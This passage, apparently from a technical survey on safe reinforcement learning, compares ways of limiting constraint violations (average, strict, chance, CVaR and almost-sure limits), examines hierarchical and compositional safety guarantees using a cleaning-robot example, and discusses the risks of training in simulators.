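An average is the right measure if harm is proportional to cost and the owner cares about the total. Suppose the robot's bumper wears out after 25,000 bumps. The steady policy reaches that number in 1,000 runs. Over the same number of runs, the erratic policy also causes 25,000 bumps on average, usually between 18,000 and 32,000, so the owner can expect to buy about as many bumpers with either policy. An average also suits energy use, because a yearly electricity bill depends on the total.

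A limit on average is not enough when the harm is an injury. If a robot is pushing against a person's hand, 19 harmless runs do not undo an injury in the twentieth. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches of a threshold may cause irreversible harm. It also mentions power grids, where violations put mechanical or thermal stress on the equipment. A limit on average can be enough for gradual wear, such as the little that each bump adds to a bumper, but not for a cable that overheats, because a light load the next day does not reverse the damage.

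### Averaging over training as well

The robot's policy changes while it learns, and the usual measure of violation averages over these changes too. Let Cₖ be the expected cost of the policy in episode k and d the budget. Liu and colleagues, whose bounds for relaxed and strict limits appeared in the previous section, measure the violation over K episodes as

max(0, Σ (Cₖ − d)).

This adds up the differences before removing negative values, so a cautious episode cancels a dangerous one. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, also define a stricter measure, which counts only the overruns:

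Σ max(0, Cₖ − d).

Suppose the robot alternates between a policy with a cost of 50 per episode and one with a cost of 0, and the budget is 25. After 1,000 episodes, the first measure is zero because the episodes under budget cancel out those over it. The second measure counts only the 500 episodes that went over budget, each by 25, for a total of 12,500. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that an algorithm can score perfectly on the first measure and still be unsafe in every other episode. They attribute the problem to the oscillations of Lagrangian methods.

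Efroni and colleagues proved that an algorithm that solves a linear program before each episode keeps the strict measure from growing faster than about √K. For Lagrangian methods, they could prove such a bound only for the measure that allows cancellation. The difference matters in practice because the linear program quickly becomes too large. Even their smaller version has about one variable for every combination of state, action and step, or 40 million for a task with 10,000 states, four actions and 1,000 steps.

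Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, achieved √K with a Lagrangian method, but at a high computational cost. The 2024 method is cheaper. It damps the swings by rewarding randomness in the policy and by reducing the price λ slightly at every update:

λ = max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(cost − d)),

where η is the step size and τ controls the damping. The method also caps the price. Its strict violation grows no faster than about K^0.93. According to Zuo and colleagues, a similar method by Kitamura and colleagues (2024) lowers the exponent to 6/7.

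Zuo and colleagues add a safety margin, so their algorithm aims for a stricter limit than the real one. The margin shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number. They prove that the strict violation then stays almost constant, however long training continues.

The exponents make a large practical difference. If the total overrun across K episodes is at most Kᵃ, at most Kᵃ/x episodes can exceed the budget by x or more, so the guaranteed limit on their share falls in proportion to K^(a−1). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

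| Method | Limit on total overrun | Increase in episodes that cuts the share of bad ones tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear program | √K | 100 times |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √K | 100 times |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | roughly 100 trillion times |
| Kitamura and colleagues, 2024 | K^(6/7) | 10 million times |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | nearly constant | 10 times |

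In a simulation on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, the 2024 damped method of Müller and colleagues did much better than its bound suggests. It settled down, while the undamped method kept breaking the constraint. Larger step sizes made the undamped method oscillate faster but did not make the oscillations smaller. Stooke and colleagues had found that larger steps did make them smaller, perhaps because they changed the step size only for the Lagrange multiplier, whereas Müller and colleagues use the same step size for the multiplier and the policy.

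The constant in the last row of the table may be enormous. The proof by Zuo and colleagues allows any amount of violation during an opening phase, and its limit on the length of that phase contains the factor H⁹, where H is the number of steps in the task. For a task of 1,000 steps, this factor alone is 10²⁷. The algorithm kept violations near zero in tests with 20 states and five steps, but the researchers had multiplied the theoretical margin by 10⁻⁵ because it was too conservative. The tests therefore support the idea of a shrinking margin but provide little evidence for the guarantee in long tasks.

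A similar gap appears when training ends, because the owner normally installs the last policy, whereas the older guarantees cover a random draw from all the policies in training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove that the last policy itself comes within ε of both the best reward and the limit after about 1/ε^3.5 evaluations of the policy gradient (the direction in which to change the policy). Many earlier proofs assumed that a run could begin in any state, which for the cleaning robot would include the edge of the stairs. The new proof does not need that assumption.

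Even the strict measure compares the budget with an expected cost. An algorithm that used the erratic policy in every episode would have a total overrun of zero, so ruling out that policy requires a different limit.

### Four stronger limits

Let C be the total cost of a single run and cₜ the cost at step t. A designer can replace the limit on the average of C with one of these:

- Chance limit: P(C > d) ≤ δ, where δ is the share of runs that may exceed the budget.
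- Tail-risk limit: CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. As in CoSHRL, the conditional value at risk (the average cost of the worst share α of runs) must stay within the budget.
- Limit at every step: cₜ ≤ ξₜ for all t, where ξₜ is the threshold at step t.
- Almost-sure limit: P(C ≤ d) = 1.

CVaR has a convenient formula:

CVaR_α(C) = min over x of x + E[max(0, C − x)]/α.

For the erratic policy with α = 0.1, the minimum is at x = 0 and equals 25/0.1 = 250. This matches the average cost over the worst tenth of runs, since half of them have a cost of 500 and the other half have a cost of zero.

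| Limit | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 25 | 25, complies | 25, complies |
| At most a 1% chance of exceeding 25 | 0%, complies | 5%, fails |
| CVaR of at most 25, with α = 0.1 | 25, complies | 250, fails |
| Never more than 25 | complies | fails |
| No bump at any step | fails in every run | fails in 5% of runs |

The ranking reverses in the last row. If a single bump is a disaster, the erratic policy is much safer, because 95% of its runs have none. Before choosing a limit, the designer has to decide whether the harm comes from the first bump or builds up over many.

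A chance limit ignores the size of an overrun. If the erratic policy's bad runs cost 1,000 instead of 500, its chance of exceeding the budget would still be 5%, but its CVaR would double. Once a run has exceeded the budget, a chance limit also gives the robot no reason to be careful for the rest of it. Nor does a chance limit guarantee that the average cost stays within the budget. A policy that costs 25 in 99% of runs and 1,000 in the rest meets the 1% limit but averages almost 35.

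A CVaR limit is stronger than a limit on the average. If the worst tenth of runs average at most 25, the average over all runs is at most 25, and no more than a tenth can exceed 25. The almost-sure limit implies all of these.

### Turning a total into a limit at each step

Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the total is equivalent to a series of limits on single steps. Let η₀ = d be the remaining budget at the start, and update it after each step:

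ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ)/γ.

The discounted total stays within d exactly when cₜ ≤ ηₜ at every step. Without discounting (γ = 1), a robot that is allowed 25 bumps and has already had 22 can have at most three more. The almost-sure limit on a total is therefore a special case of an almost-sure limit at each step whose threshold depends on what has happened so far.

The same conversion turns a limit on the average total cost into limits on the average cost at each step, but it doesn't make the limit any stricter. The new limits still apply to averages, so the erratic policy still complies.

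With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a robot's remaining cost budget grows from 25 to about 68 if it causes no bumps in its first 100 steps. This is another reason not to discount costs in a long task.

The equivalence also requires that costs are never negative. If cost measures the charge the robot uses and recharging counts as a negative cost, the total could end within the budget even though the battery went flat halfway through. McMahan and Zhu (2024) studied limits that the running total must respect at every step with probability 1. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) notes that they also showed that some of these problems are computationally hard.

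Wachi and colleagues consider limits at each step easier to handle than limits on totals, both in theory and in practice. The methods they list that guarantee safety during training typically use limits at each step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a limit on the total into limits at each step while the agent is running. Its method calculates a threshold from the remaining budget, the remaining steps and the context, then changes any proposed action that exceeds it. If the robot has a budget of 10 left for 400 steps, an even split would allow a cost of 0.025 per step. The threshold could be higher in a cluttered room and lower in an empty hall.

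### Why a limit on every run needs memory

Suppose the robot has to cross the hall before it cleans the bedroom. In half of its runs the hall is tidy, and the robot has five bumps while crossing it. In the other half the hall is cluttered, and it has 20. At the bedroom door, the robot can clean the middle of the room, where it cleans 30 tiles and has ten more bumps, or follow the wall, where it cleans ten tiles and has no more bumps. The limit is 25 bumps.

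| Limit | Choice at the bedroom door | Total bumps | Average tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | always the middle | 15 or 30 | 30 |
| In every run, without memory | always the wall | 5 or 20 | 10 |
| In every run, with memory | middle after a tidy hall, wall after a cluttered one | 15 or 20 | 20 |

The average limit allows the robot to clean the middle every time, since it averages 22.5 bumps, even though half of its runs exceed 25. Under a limit on every run, a robot whose state contains only its position has to follow the wall every time, because it cannot tell at the door whether it has caused five bumps or 20. Choosing at random does not help, because any chance of cleaning the middle after a cluttered hall would break the limit.

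HiLiTE's backward cost estimate would not help, because it averages over runs. The robot needs the actual count.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore defines safety in terms of both the state and the remaining budget. The middle of the bedroom is acceptable with 20 bumps left but unacceptable with five. The method can track several budgets at once, such as one for bumps and one for noise.

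### Adding the remaining budget to the state

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and changes the reward to discourage the agent from exceeding it. A simple way to do this is to give the normal reward while the remaining budget is at or above zero, and a large penalty at every step after it falls below. Because the new state contains everything the agent needs to know about its past costs, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with a Bellman equation. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve it without a Lagrange multiplier.

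One policy can also work under several limits. A robot that has learned to act with 25, ten or two bumps left could start a run with a limit of ten, if it has had enough practice at that level. Sootla and colleagues report that their method can outperform the leading alternatives when meeting the constraint is very important.

As with any fixed penalty, the designer must make this penalty large enough to outweigh the reward from risky actions. The robot also has to learn which actions use up the budget, so it may exceed it during training. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists *Sauté RL* as safe after convergence, not during training. Simmer, a related method also from 2022, changes the budget on a schedule during training and, according to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, made exploration safer in experiments.

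Remembering the budget also makes the learning problem larger. With 25 bumps allowed, the counter can take 26 values, plus one for an exceeded budget, so there are up to 27 times as many states. If the number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of states, as in several of the bounds in the previous section, learning could take up to 27 times as long. Neural networks may learn faster than this, because behaviour with 14 bumps left should be much like behaviour with 15.

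The strict limit itself also reduces how much the robot in the bedroom example cleans. Even with perfect memory, it cleans 20 tiles on average under the strict limit, compared with 30 under the average one. Wachi and colleagues likewise note that almost-sure limits usually reduce reward.

An almost-sure limit can also be impossible to meet. Suppose the robot has an unavoidable one-in-a-thousand chance of a bump at each of its 1,000 steps. It will average one bump per run, and its chance of exceeding the limit of 25 is less than one in 10²⁷. Yet that chance is above zero, so no policy satisfies the almost-sure limit. It would be more sensible here to limit the chance of more than 25 bumps to one in a million.

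An agent can keep a budget exactly, even while learning, when it knows in advance how much of the budget each action will use. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) assumes that doing nothing is always possible and uses none of the budget. A mechanism that blocks every action that would exceed the remaining budget therefore always leaves the agent an allowed action, and the total never exceeds the limit. This works for quantities such as the number of doses a medical controller gives. It does not prevent collisions or dangerously low blood sugar, because these depend on chance events after the action. To prevent those, the agent needs a shield or some other way to predict the consequences.

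### Standing restrictions on language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a limit on the harmfulness of the whole answer is a limit on a trajectory. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) adds the remaining safety budget to the state, alongside the prompt and the text so far. Each token can use up part of the budget. As with the robot, this replaces a hand-tuned Lagrange multiplier, and it allows proofs of almost-sure compliance with the limit.

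An agent built on a language model may have to obey a restriction throughout a long task. Suppose its owner tells it at the start to spend no more than $50. Whether a purchase at step 800 is allowed depends on all the earlier ones. If the agent's software has removed or shortened the record of those purchases to make room for newer text, the model may no longer have the information it needs to comply. How often agents break such restrictions late in a task would have to be measured.

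Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit without relying on the model's memory. It can track the total spent and refuse any payment larger than the remainder, since the price is known in advance and buying nothing is always possible. A restriction such as "do not share confidential information" is harder to enforce this way, because someone first has to specify which messages would break it.

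## Whether dividing a task makes the whole of it safer

A robot that can clean each room safely still has to get from one room to the next, and its battery and its limit on bumps must cover all the rooms together. Some researchers have tested the safety of the whole run by training two-level agents and counting the harm in complete episodes. Others have worked out what each part must guarantee for any guarantee to hold for the whole run.

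### A safety check at each level

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) describes one of the most direct experiments. Its agent, ITES, has an upper policy that sets a new subgoal every 10 or 20 steps and a lower policy that chooses the actions in between. The lower policy earns more reward the closer it gets to the subgoal. ITES also learns a cost model, which estimates the probability that a place is safe, and a world model, which only has to be accurate for the few steps to the next subgoal.

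The upper policy learns to minimise

−Q + β₁D − β₂P + λQ_c.

Q is the return the agent expects if it chooses this subgoal, D is a penalty for subgoals too far away to reach in time, and P is the cost model's probability that the subgoal is safe. Q_c is the cost the agent expects over the rest of the episode. The designer fixes β₁ and β₂ in advance, while λ is a Lagrange multiplier that rises whenever Q_c exceeds the budget.

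Gorbov and colleagues added Q_c to account for the safety of the route to a subgoal, because P rates only the subgoal itself. Without Q_c, the upper policy could learn to choose safe spots behind an obstacle, which the lower policy could reach only by a long detour it had not mastered. For example, the cleaning robot can stand safely on the far side of the landing, but the straight line there runs along the top of the stairs.

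Q_c also gives late harm more weight than a flat agent with the same discount factor would, because it discounts once per subgoal instead of once per step. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps per subgoal, a cost 480 steps away keeps 79% of its weight, compared with less than 1% if it were discounted at every step.

The lower policy has its own safety term. At each update, the world model imagines the next n steps, with n drawn at random, and the cost model rates the state at the end. The researchers also tried adding up the danger over all the imagined steps, but training became less stable and the agent less safe. Drawing n at random improves only the average safety of the imagined path, which can be high even when one step is disastrous. If one of 19 imagined steps is certain to break a vase and the other 18 are harmless, the path's average safety is still about 95%.

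### Reaching the goal within the budget

The researchers built three test tasks. In two of them, a simulated four-legged ant has up to 500 steps to reach a goal in a maze, and each step too close to a wall adds 1 to the cost. One maze is C-shaped, with a budget of 25, and the other is W-shaped, with a budget of 200. In the third task, a robot arm has 100 steps to push an object to a target, and each step the object spends in a hazardous zone adds 1 to the cost. The table gives the success rate and cost of the final policies, averaged over five random seeds.

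| Method | C-shaped maze (budget 25) | W-shaped maze (budget 200) | Pushing (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 88%, cost 15.2 | 35%, cost 183 | 42%, cost 12.8 |
| SafeDreamer | 0%, cost 13 | 0%, cost 216.3 | 0%, cost 6.7 |
| CUP | 0%, cost 6.8 | 0%, cost 103.5 | 1%, cost 46.1 |
| FOCOPS | 0%, cost 19.4 | 0%, cost 141 | 0%, cost 55.8 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 20%, cost 41.2 | 0%, cost 105 | 0%, cost 51.3 |
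| TD3 with a Lagrange multiplier | 13%, cost 133.5 | 0%, cost 128.7 | 5%, cost 54.7 |
| The same, with practice subgoals | 38%, cost 83.6 | 5%, cost 154 | not reported |

All methods below ITES use flat policies. CUP and FOCOPS belong to the same family as constrained policy optimization, and TD3 is a standard algorithm for continuous movement. In the C-shaped maze, SafeDreamer, CUP and FOCOPS stayed within the budget but never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues explain that these agents looked safe mainly because they stayed put.

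Much of this failure comes from the reward, which depends on the straight-line distance to the goal. In the C-shaped maze, the ant has to move away from the goal to get round a wall, so a flat policy that follows the reward stops at the wall. Flat agents might do much better with a reward based on the distance along the corridors, but the comparison does not include any trained that way. The subgoals may therefore have helped by overcoming a misleading reward, which is a different benefit from making a long task safer.

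ITES did less well in the W-shaped maze. The budget of 200 allows the ant to spend 40% of a full episode too close to a wall. ITES stayed within that budget but still reached the goal only about a third of the time.

### What the division itself contributed

Comparing ITES with two other hierarchical agents helps to separate the effect of subgoals from that of safety checks. One is HRAC, which ignores cost and is the method on which the researchers built ITES. The other is HRAC with a Lagrange multiplier on its upper policy. In the C-shaped maze, all three agents reached the goal in about 90% of episodes, so subgoals were enough to solve the maze even without safety checks. The cost model and world model reduced cost, by 42% according to Gorbov and colleagues. If that figure compares ITES's final cost of 15.2 with that of the Lagrangian version, the Lagrangian version ended at about 26, just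 over the budget.

The researchers then removed the safety terms from one level at a time. The check on subgoals lowered the cost substantially, and adding the check on actions lowered it further and made the runs more consistent. Without the check on actions, the ant could break the limit on its way to a safe subgoal.

Another test comes closer to isolating the effect of dividing the task. The researchers removed the upper policy and trained a flat agent that used the world model to check the next 10 steps. In a Safety Gym navigation task, its cost was much higher than that of ITES. The flat agent could not look further ahead because the world model's predictions became unreliable, whereas ITES could plan one 10-step stretch after another. This supports the view that dividing a task can make it safer. However, removing the upper policy also removed its estimate of long-term cost, so some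 of the difference may come from that estimate rather than the subgoals.

A method can also succeed more often within the budget while causing more harm. In the same navigation task, with a budget of 40, ITES scored 19.6 at a cost of 32.8, while SafeDreamer scored 12 at a cost of 10.3. With a simulated car, ITES scored 18.3 at a cost of 21.7, and SafeDreamer scored 6.6 at a cost of 0. An owner who wants the most work done within the budget would choose ITES, and one who wants the fewest bumps would choose SafeDreamer.

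In the grid tests of Pankayaraj and Varakantham, as in the maze, flat constrained methods did worse than a hierarchical one. Zhang and Guo, in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, report higher rewards and fewer violations than existing methods on several benchmarks. Some navigation methods pair a policy that proposes subgoals with one that pursues them under a limit on total cost. These methods rely more on the lower level for safety than ITES does.

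### Short episodes, uneven runs and unsafe practice

Gorbov and colleagues call their mazes and pushing task "long-horizon" partly because the robots have many joints and are hard to control. The pushing task lasts only 100 steps, while the Safety Gym tasks they call "short-horizon" take 100 to 200 steps to complete, with robots that are much easier to steer. The results therefore reflect the difficulty of controlling complicated robots as much as the length of the tasks, and none of the experiments tests harm that occurs long after the action that caused it.

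The average costs also hide large differences. For the C-shaped maze, the researchers give ITES's cost as 15.2 ± 17.3. Costs cannot be negative, so if all five runs had stayed within the budget of 25 and averaged 15.2, their standard deviation could have been at most about 13. If 17.3 is the standard deviation over the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the budget. Gorbov and colleagues claim in the preprint that ITES met the budget consistently across seeds, but in the abstract of the journal version they claim only that the mean costs were below it.

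ITES also had to encounter a good deal of danger to learn to recognise it. It begins by taking 30,000 random steps, or 60 full episodes in the maze, to train its two models. The cost model then identified only 20–30% of the hazardous states, and it took about 500,000 steps to become competent. The ant receives its own position and movements but no information about the walls, so it can discover hazardous places only by entering them. ITES is therefore better evidence about the safety of a finished policy than about safe exploration.

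### Fifty parts that are each 99% safe

Experiments with a few hundred steps cannot show what happens when a task has many more parts. If each part is safe with probability 0.99, whatever happened before it, then a task with 50 parts is safe with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

| Number of parts | Whole task safe, if each part is 99% safe | Risk per part that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
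| 5 | 95% | about 1% |
| 10 | 90% | about 0.5% |
| 50 | 61% | about 0.1% |

Dividing a run into more parts does not change its total risk. At a risk of 0.005% per step, a 1,000-step run has about a 5% chance of a violation, whether the designer divides it into five parts with a 1% risk each or 50 parts with a 0.1% risk each. Dividing a run makes it safer only if it leads to better policies for the parts, for example because a 20-step behaviour is easier to learn or check.

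The parts do not all need the same standard. If four rooms carry a 0.5% risk each, the landing can carry 3% and the total will still be within 5%. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, automated this choice. In one of their tasks, an agent has to cross a labyrinth with a success rate of at least 95%, and touching the lava in some of the rooms counts as failure. A separate policy handles each room. The method works as follows:

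1. Calculate the lowest success rates for the individual rooms that would allow some route to meet the 95% target.
2. Train the policy that is furthest below its required rate, and measure its success again.
3. If a policy has used up its training allowance, treat its measured success rate as the best it can do.
4. Recalculate the requirements, and repeat until some route meets the target or none can.

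In the experiments, the agent learned to plan around difficult rooms, and it never trained policies for rooms it did not need. This can reduce exploration risk, because a robot that does not have to cross the landing need not practise there. But the method does not make practice safe in the rooms where the agent does train. The researchers' simplest reward gives 1 point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise, so the agent would learn about lava by touching it.

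### Where one part ends and the next begins

A part's average success rate is not enough to predict how it will perform in a sequence. Suppose the robot's bedroom policy always succeeds from 98% of its starting positions and succeeds half the time from the other 2%. A test with random starting positions would give a success rate of 99%. But if the hall policy always leaves the robot in one of the bad positions, the bedroom policy will fail in half of all runs.

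Neary and colleagues avoid this problem with two conditions. First, when one part can follow another, every state in which the earlier part may end must be a permitted starting state for the later one. Second, each part must reach its required success rate from every permitted starting state, not just on average. They prove that the whole task then succeeds at least as often as the high-level plan predicts.

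These conditions also cover failures that tend to occur together. In the formal model, a faulty stair sensor is part of the state, even if the robot cannot detect the fault. A part that may start with a faulty sensor has to meet its requirement even then. The designer can therefore multiply the success rates without assuming that failures are independent.

The same applies to battery charge. If the bedroom policy needs at least 30% charge, the hall policy must end with at least that much, or the bedroom policy must learn to cope with less. The designer has to write this requirement down before joining the two policies. Otherwise, the robot could clean well but run out of power in the fifth room because nobody specified how much charge each policy had to leave for the next.

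Many hierarchical agents have no such conditions. ITES sets a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, wherever the robot is. *S3* (2026) calls the state the robot has reached the "landing state" to distinguish it from the subgoal that the upper policy chose. An upper policy may also learn to work around an unreliable lower one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can hide faults, and recommends testing each lower-level skill separately. It adds that a language model used as the upper level may propose subgoals that sound plausible but are physically impossible, so each subgoal must pass a check against hard limits before the robot acts on it.

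Testing each part separately can take more steps than testing the whole task. To show with 95% confidence that a part fails at most once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. For 50 parts of 20 steps each, that comes to three million steps. Showing with the same confidence that the whole 1,000-step task fails at most 5% of the time takes 59 runs without a failure, or 59,000 steps. Testing the parts would also have to cover all their possible starting states, which Neary and colleagues could only sample.

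Testing the parts is worth the effort when the robot reuses them. In one experiment, Neary and colleagues solved a task in a new environment by combining policies they had already trained. Their method correctly predicted, without taking any steps in that environment, that the combination would meet its target.

### Dividing one budget among the parts

A limit on every part does not keep the whole within the same limit. If a robot may cause 25 bumps in a run and each of five rooms has its own limit of 25, the total could reach 125. The simplest solution is to give each room a limit of five. What this guarantees depends on the kind of limit:

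| Limit in each of five rooms | Result for the whole run |
|---|---|
| An average of at most 5 bumps | An average of at most 25 |
| At most a 1% chance of more than 5 | At most a 5% chance of more than 25 |
| An average of at most 5 in the worst tenth of runs | An average of at most 25 in the worst tenth of runs |
| Never more than 5 | Never more than 25 |

Each row applies even if bad runs in different rooms tend to occur together, as long as the room limits hold for the robot as it actually arrives from the previous room. Only the second row weakens as the number of rooms grows.

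Simple addition can be too cautious. For the two trips in the earlier example, it gives an average of 20 bumps in the worst tenth of cases. The route planner of Lu and colleagues would treat the trips as independent and calculate an average of 11.

Equal shares can also be wasteful. A robot that causes one bump in a tidy hall and nine in a cluttered bedroom is well within its total limit of 25 but has broken the bedroom's limit of five. An upper policy could instead decide each share during the run. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) does this for a limited resource. After choosing a subgoal, the upper policy gives it any amount from zero to whatever is left, and learns from the results how much to give each kind of subgoal. The total can never exceed the supply, because the agent decides how much to use. Bumps are harder to divide, since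 the robot may exceed a room's share by accident.

ITES does not divide its budget or track how much of it has been used. At every decision, the condition on its upper policy compares the expected future cost with the full budget. An ant that has already used 20 of its 25 units still meets the condition if it expects to use another 24. If the policy meets the condition at the start of an episode, its average total cost should be within the budget, but the condition does not correct an episode that has begun badly.

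### What a proof about composed policies covers

Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, prove a more general result about combining short policies. They begin with a simplified model of the task, in which each state stands for a block of detailed states, such as a room. An action might be "go from the hall to the bedroom". The model predicts how much reward the robot will earn in the hall, and how likely it is to leave by the bedroom door, with a discount for the time it takes.

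An action is realizable if some option can match these predictions, to within small errors α for reward and β for the exits, from every state in which the robot may enter the block. This can be difficult if a room has several entrances. In one of their examples, with γ = 0.95, an exit is 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another, so its discounted probability is at most 0.57 from the first and 0.34 from the second. A single prediction cannot fit both, so the simplified model may take into account which block the robot came from.

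If all the actions are realizable, the designer can make a plan in the simplified model and carry it out with the matching options. The reward will fall short of the model's prediction by at most

α/(1 − γ)² + βN/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)),

where N is the number of blocks and γ̄ is the discount factor in the simplified model. The formula does not contain the number of detailed states, which may be infinite, and the designer can train the option for each room without optimising the whole route. This is a strong argument for division, since it turns one large learning problem into many small ones with a known maximum loss.

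The small problems have to be solved very accurately, though. With ten rooms, γ = 0.99, γ̄ = 0.9 and no error in the rewards, the maximum loss is a million times β. The highest possible return is 100, so guaranteeing a loss of at most one point requires β to be at most one millionth. Because β can be at most 0.01, this means predicting the exits to within one part in 10,000. Real losses may be far below this worst case.

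Cipollone and colleagues also prove that the simplified model can have a shorter effective horizon only if the robot stays in each block for many steps and rewards are rare. Dividing a corridor into single tiles, for example, would not shorten the task.

Each option is learned by solving a constrained Markov decision process inside its block. The agent maximises its reward there, while its discounted probability of leaving by each exit must reach a minimum. These constraints make the parts fit together but don't directly limit bumps or falls. A high minimum for the bedroom door does limit how often the robot can leave by the stairs, but a faster route can meet that minimum despite being more dangerous. Suppose the minimum is 0.81 and γ is 0.99. A careful route that always reaches the door in 20 steps passes with a discounted probability of 0.82. A ten-step route would pass even if the robot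 fell down the stairs in 10% of runs, because 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.814.

The theorem likewise limits lost reward, so it covers harm only as far as the reward reflects that harm. A policy that falls at the start of one run in a hundred, and earns nothing more in that run, loses at most about one point in 100 on average. A designer could add a limit on bumps to each room's learning problem, but would then have to divide the total bump budget among the rooms and prove separately that the whole task stays within it.

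The researchers' learning algorithm, RARL, needs a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the number of blocks. This guarantee assumes that someone supplies the division into blocks and a simplified model that is never too pessimistic. The algorithm can correct rewards that are too high in this model, but the predicted transitions between blocks must already be achievable to within β. The method used inside each block must also find, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy that nearly meets its constraints. That requirement applies only to the policy it eventually returns, so the agent may break the constraints while learning.

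RARL trains each option on the states in which the robot currently tends to enter the block, not on all possible entry states. When it adds a new option for the hall, the robot may start to enter the bedroom from a different side. Cipollone and colleagues also assume that the existing bedroom option will still work, and they treat the exception as a marginal issue. The effect on average reward may be marginal, but a change in entry states is why the bedroom policy with a 99% success rate failed in half of its runs.

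## Whether risky practice can be confined to simulators and test environments

Many engineers would deal with exploration risk by moving the practice to a simulator or test environment. A cleaning robot would learn in a simulated house, where it can fall down the stairs thousands of times without damage, and its owner would receive only the finished policy. If this works, nobody needs to enforce a safety constraint during training, because the robot makes its mistakes only in simulation.

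### Practice that hurts nobody

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 km a year, would need 32 years to drive that far. The policy learned without examples of human driving, so its early attempts would have been lethal on a public road. After training, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. It also beat earlier systems in tests built from recordings of real traffic, but it did not drive a real car.

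*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a racing drone trained in simulation. The team recorded some real flights to correct the simulator's errors. The drone then won 15 of 25 real races against three human champions. But each race lasted well under a minute, which left little time for the remaining errors to matter.

### How simulator errors grow with length

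Suppose a simulated move uses one unit of charge, while a real move on carpet uses 1.05. On a 40-move trip with 50 units in the battery, the robot uses two units more than it planned and gets home easily. On a 400-move trip with 410 units, the same error per move means it stops after 390 moves, ten short of its dock.

The same thing can happen with chance events. Let ε be the largest error, at any single step, in the probability that the simulator assigns to any set of next states. The probability of a violation during a run of H steps can then differ between the simulator and the real house by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, the same formula as for accumulating risk. With ε = 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 steps and 9.5% for 1,000 steps. In the worst case, a policy that falls in 1% of its simulated 1,000-step runs could therefore fall in more than 10% of real ones. Errors in position usually do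 less damage, because the robot can detect where it is and steer back, though it cannot recover charge it has already used.

Engineers often reduce the problem by training in many versions of the simulator, a technique called domain randomisation. If each move uses between 0.9 and 1.2 units of charge, depending on the version, the robot learns to start a 400-move trip only when it has about 480 units. It can then cope with the carpet, though it wastes some charge. However, the technique covers only the conditions the engineers thought to vary.

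This matters most for rare hazards. If a cat crosses the robot's path in one real run out of 10,000 and the simulator has no cats, a billion simulated runs will teach the robot nothing about them. Engineers who know about cats can put one in every tenth simulated run, so that the robot meets a cat 10,000 times in 100,000 runs instead of about ten. A simulator is therefore excellent for practising with known dangers, but someone has to identify those dangers first.

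Training also favors behavior that exploits a simulator's mistakes. Suppose a simulator error lets the top stair hold the robot's weight when it approaches at one particular angle, and crossing there saves time. If only one approach in 1,000 uses that angle, engineers who test random approaches will find the simulator 99.9% accurate. But the learning algorithm selects whatever behavior earns the most reward, so the trained robot may approach at that angle every time and fall on real stairs.

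### What a cautious record leaves out

Recorded data comes from the real world, so it avoids a simulator's errors, and an agent can learn from it without taking risks. But Chen and colleagues' guarantee required the data to cover every action of the best safe policy, and careful operators seldom produce such data.

If operators always keep the robot at least 50 cm from the stairs, their logs are the same whether the floor is level right up to the edge or starts to slope 30 cm from it. No algorithm can determine from those logs how close the robot may safely go. Similarly, if the operators recall the robot whenever its charge falls below 40%, their logs contain no record of a flat battery, but also no evidence of how far the robot can travel on 20%.

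An algorithm that stays close to the recorded behaviour, as Chen and colleagues' does, inherits the operators' safety margins, including the unnecessary ones. To find the actual limit of safe operation, someone has to operate closer to it, which is also exploration, but with a person taking the risk.

Staying close to the logged data is harder in a long task. Suppose a robot that imitates its operators has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, and a mistake takes it somewhere the operators never went, where it has nothing to imitate and stays lost for the rest of the run. On average, it spends about half a step in such places during a 100-step run and about 48 steps during a 1,000-step run, nearly a hundred times as many.

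Larger and more varied logs help. The combined records of 100,000 household robots would include many flat batteries and some falls, and a new robot could learn from all of them. Earlier owners would already have suffered the harm, which is a good reason to keep the records but does not make the original exploration safe.

### Practising with real tools

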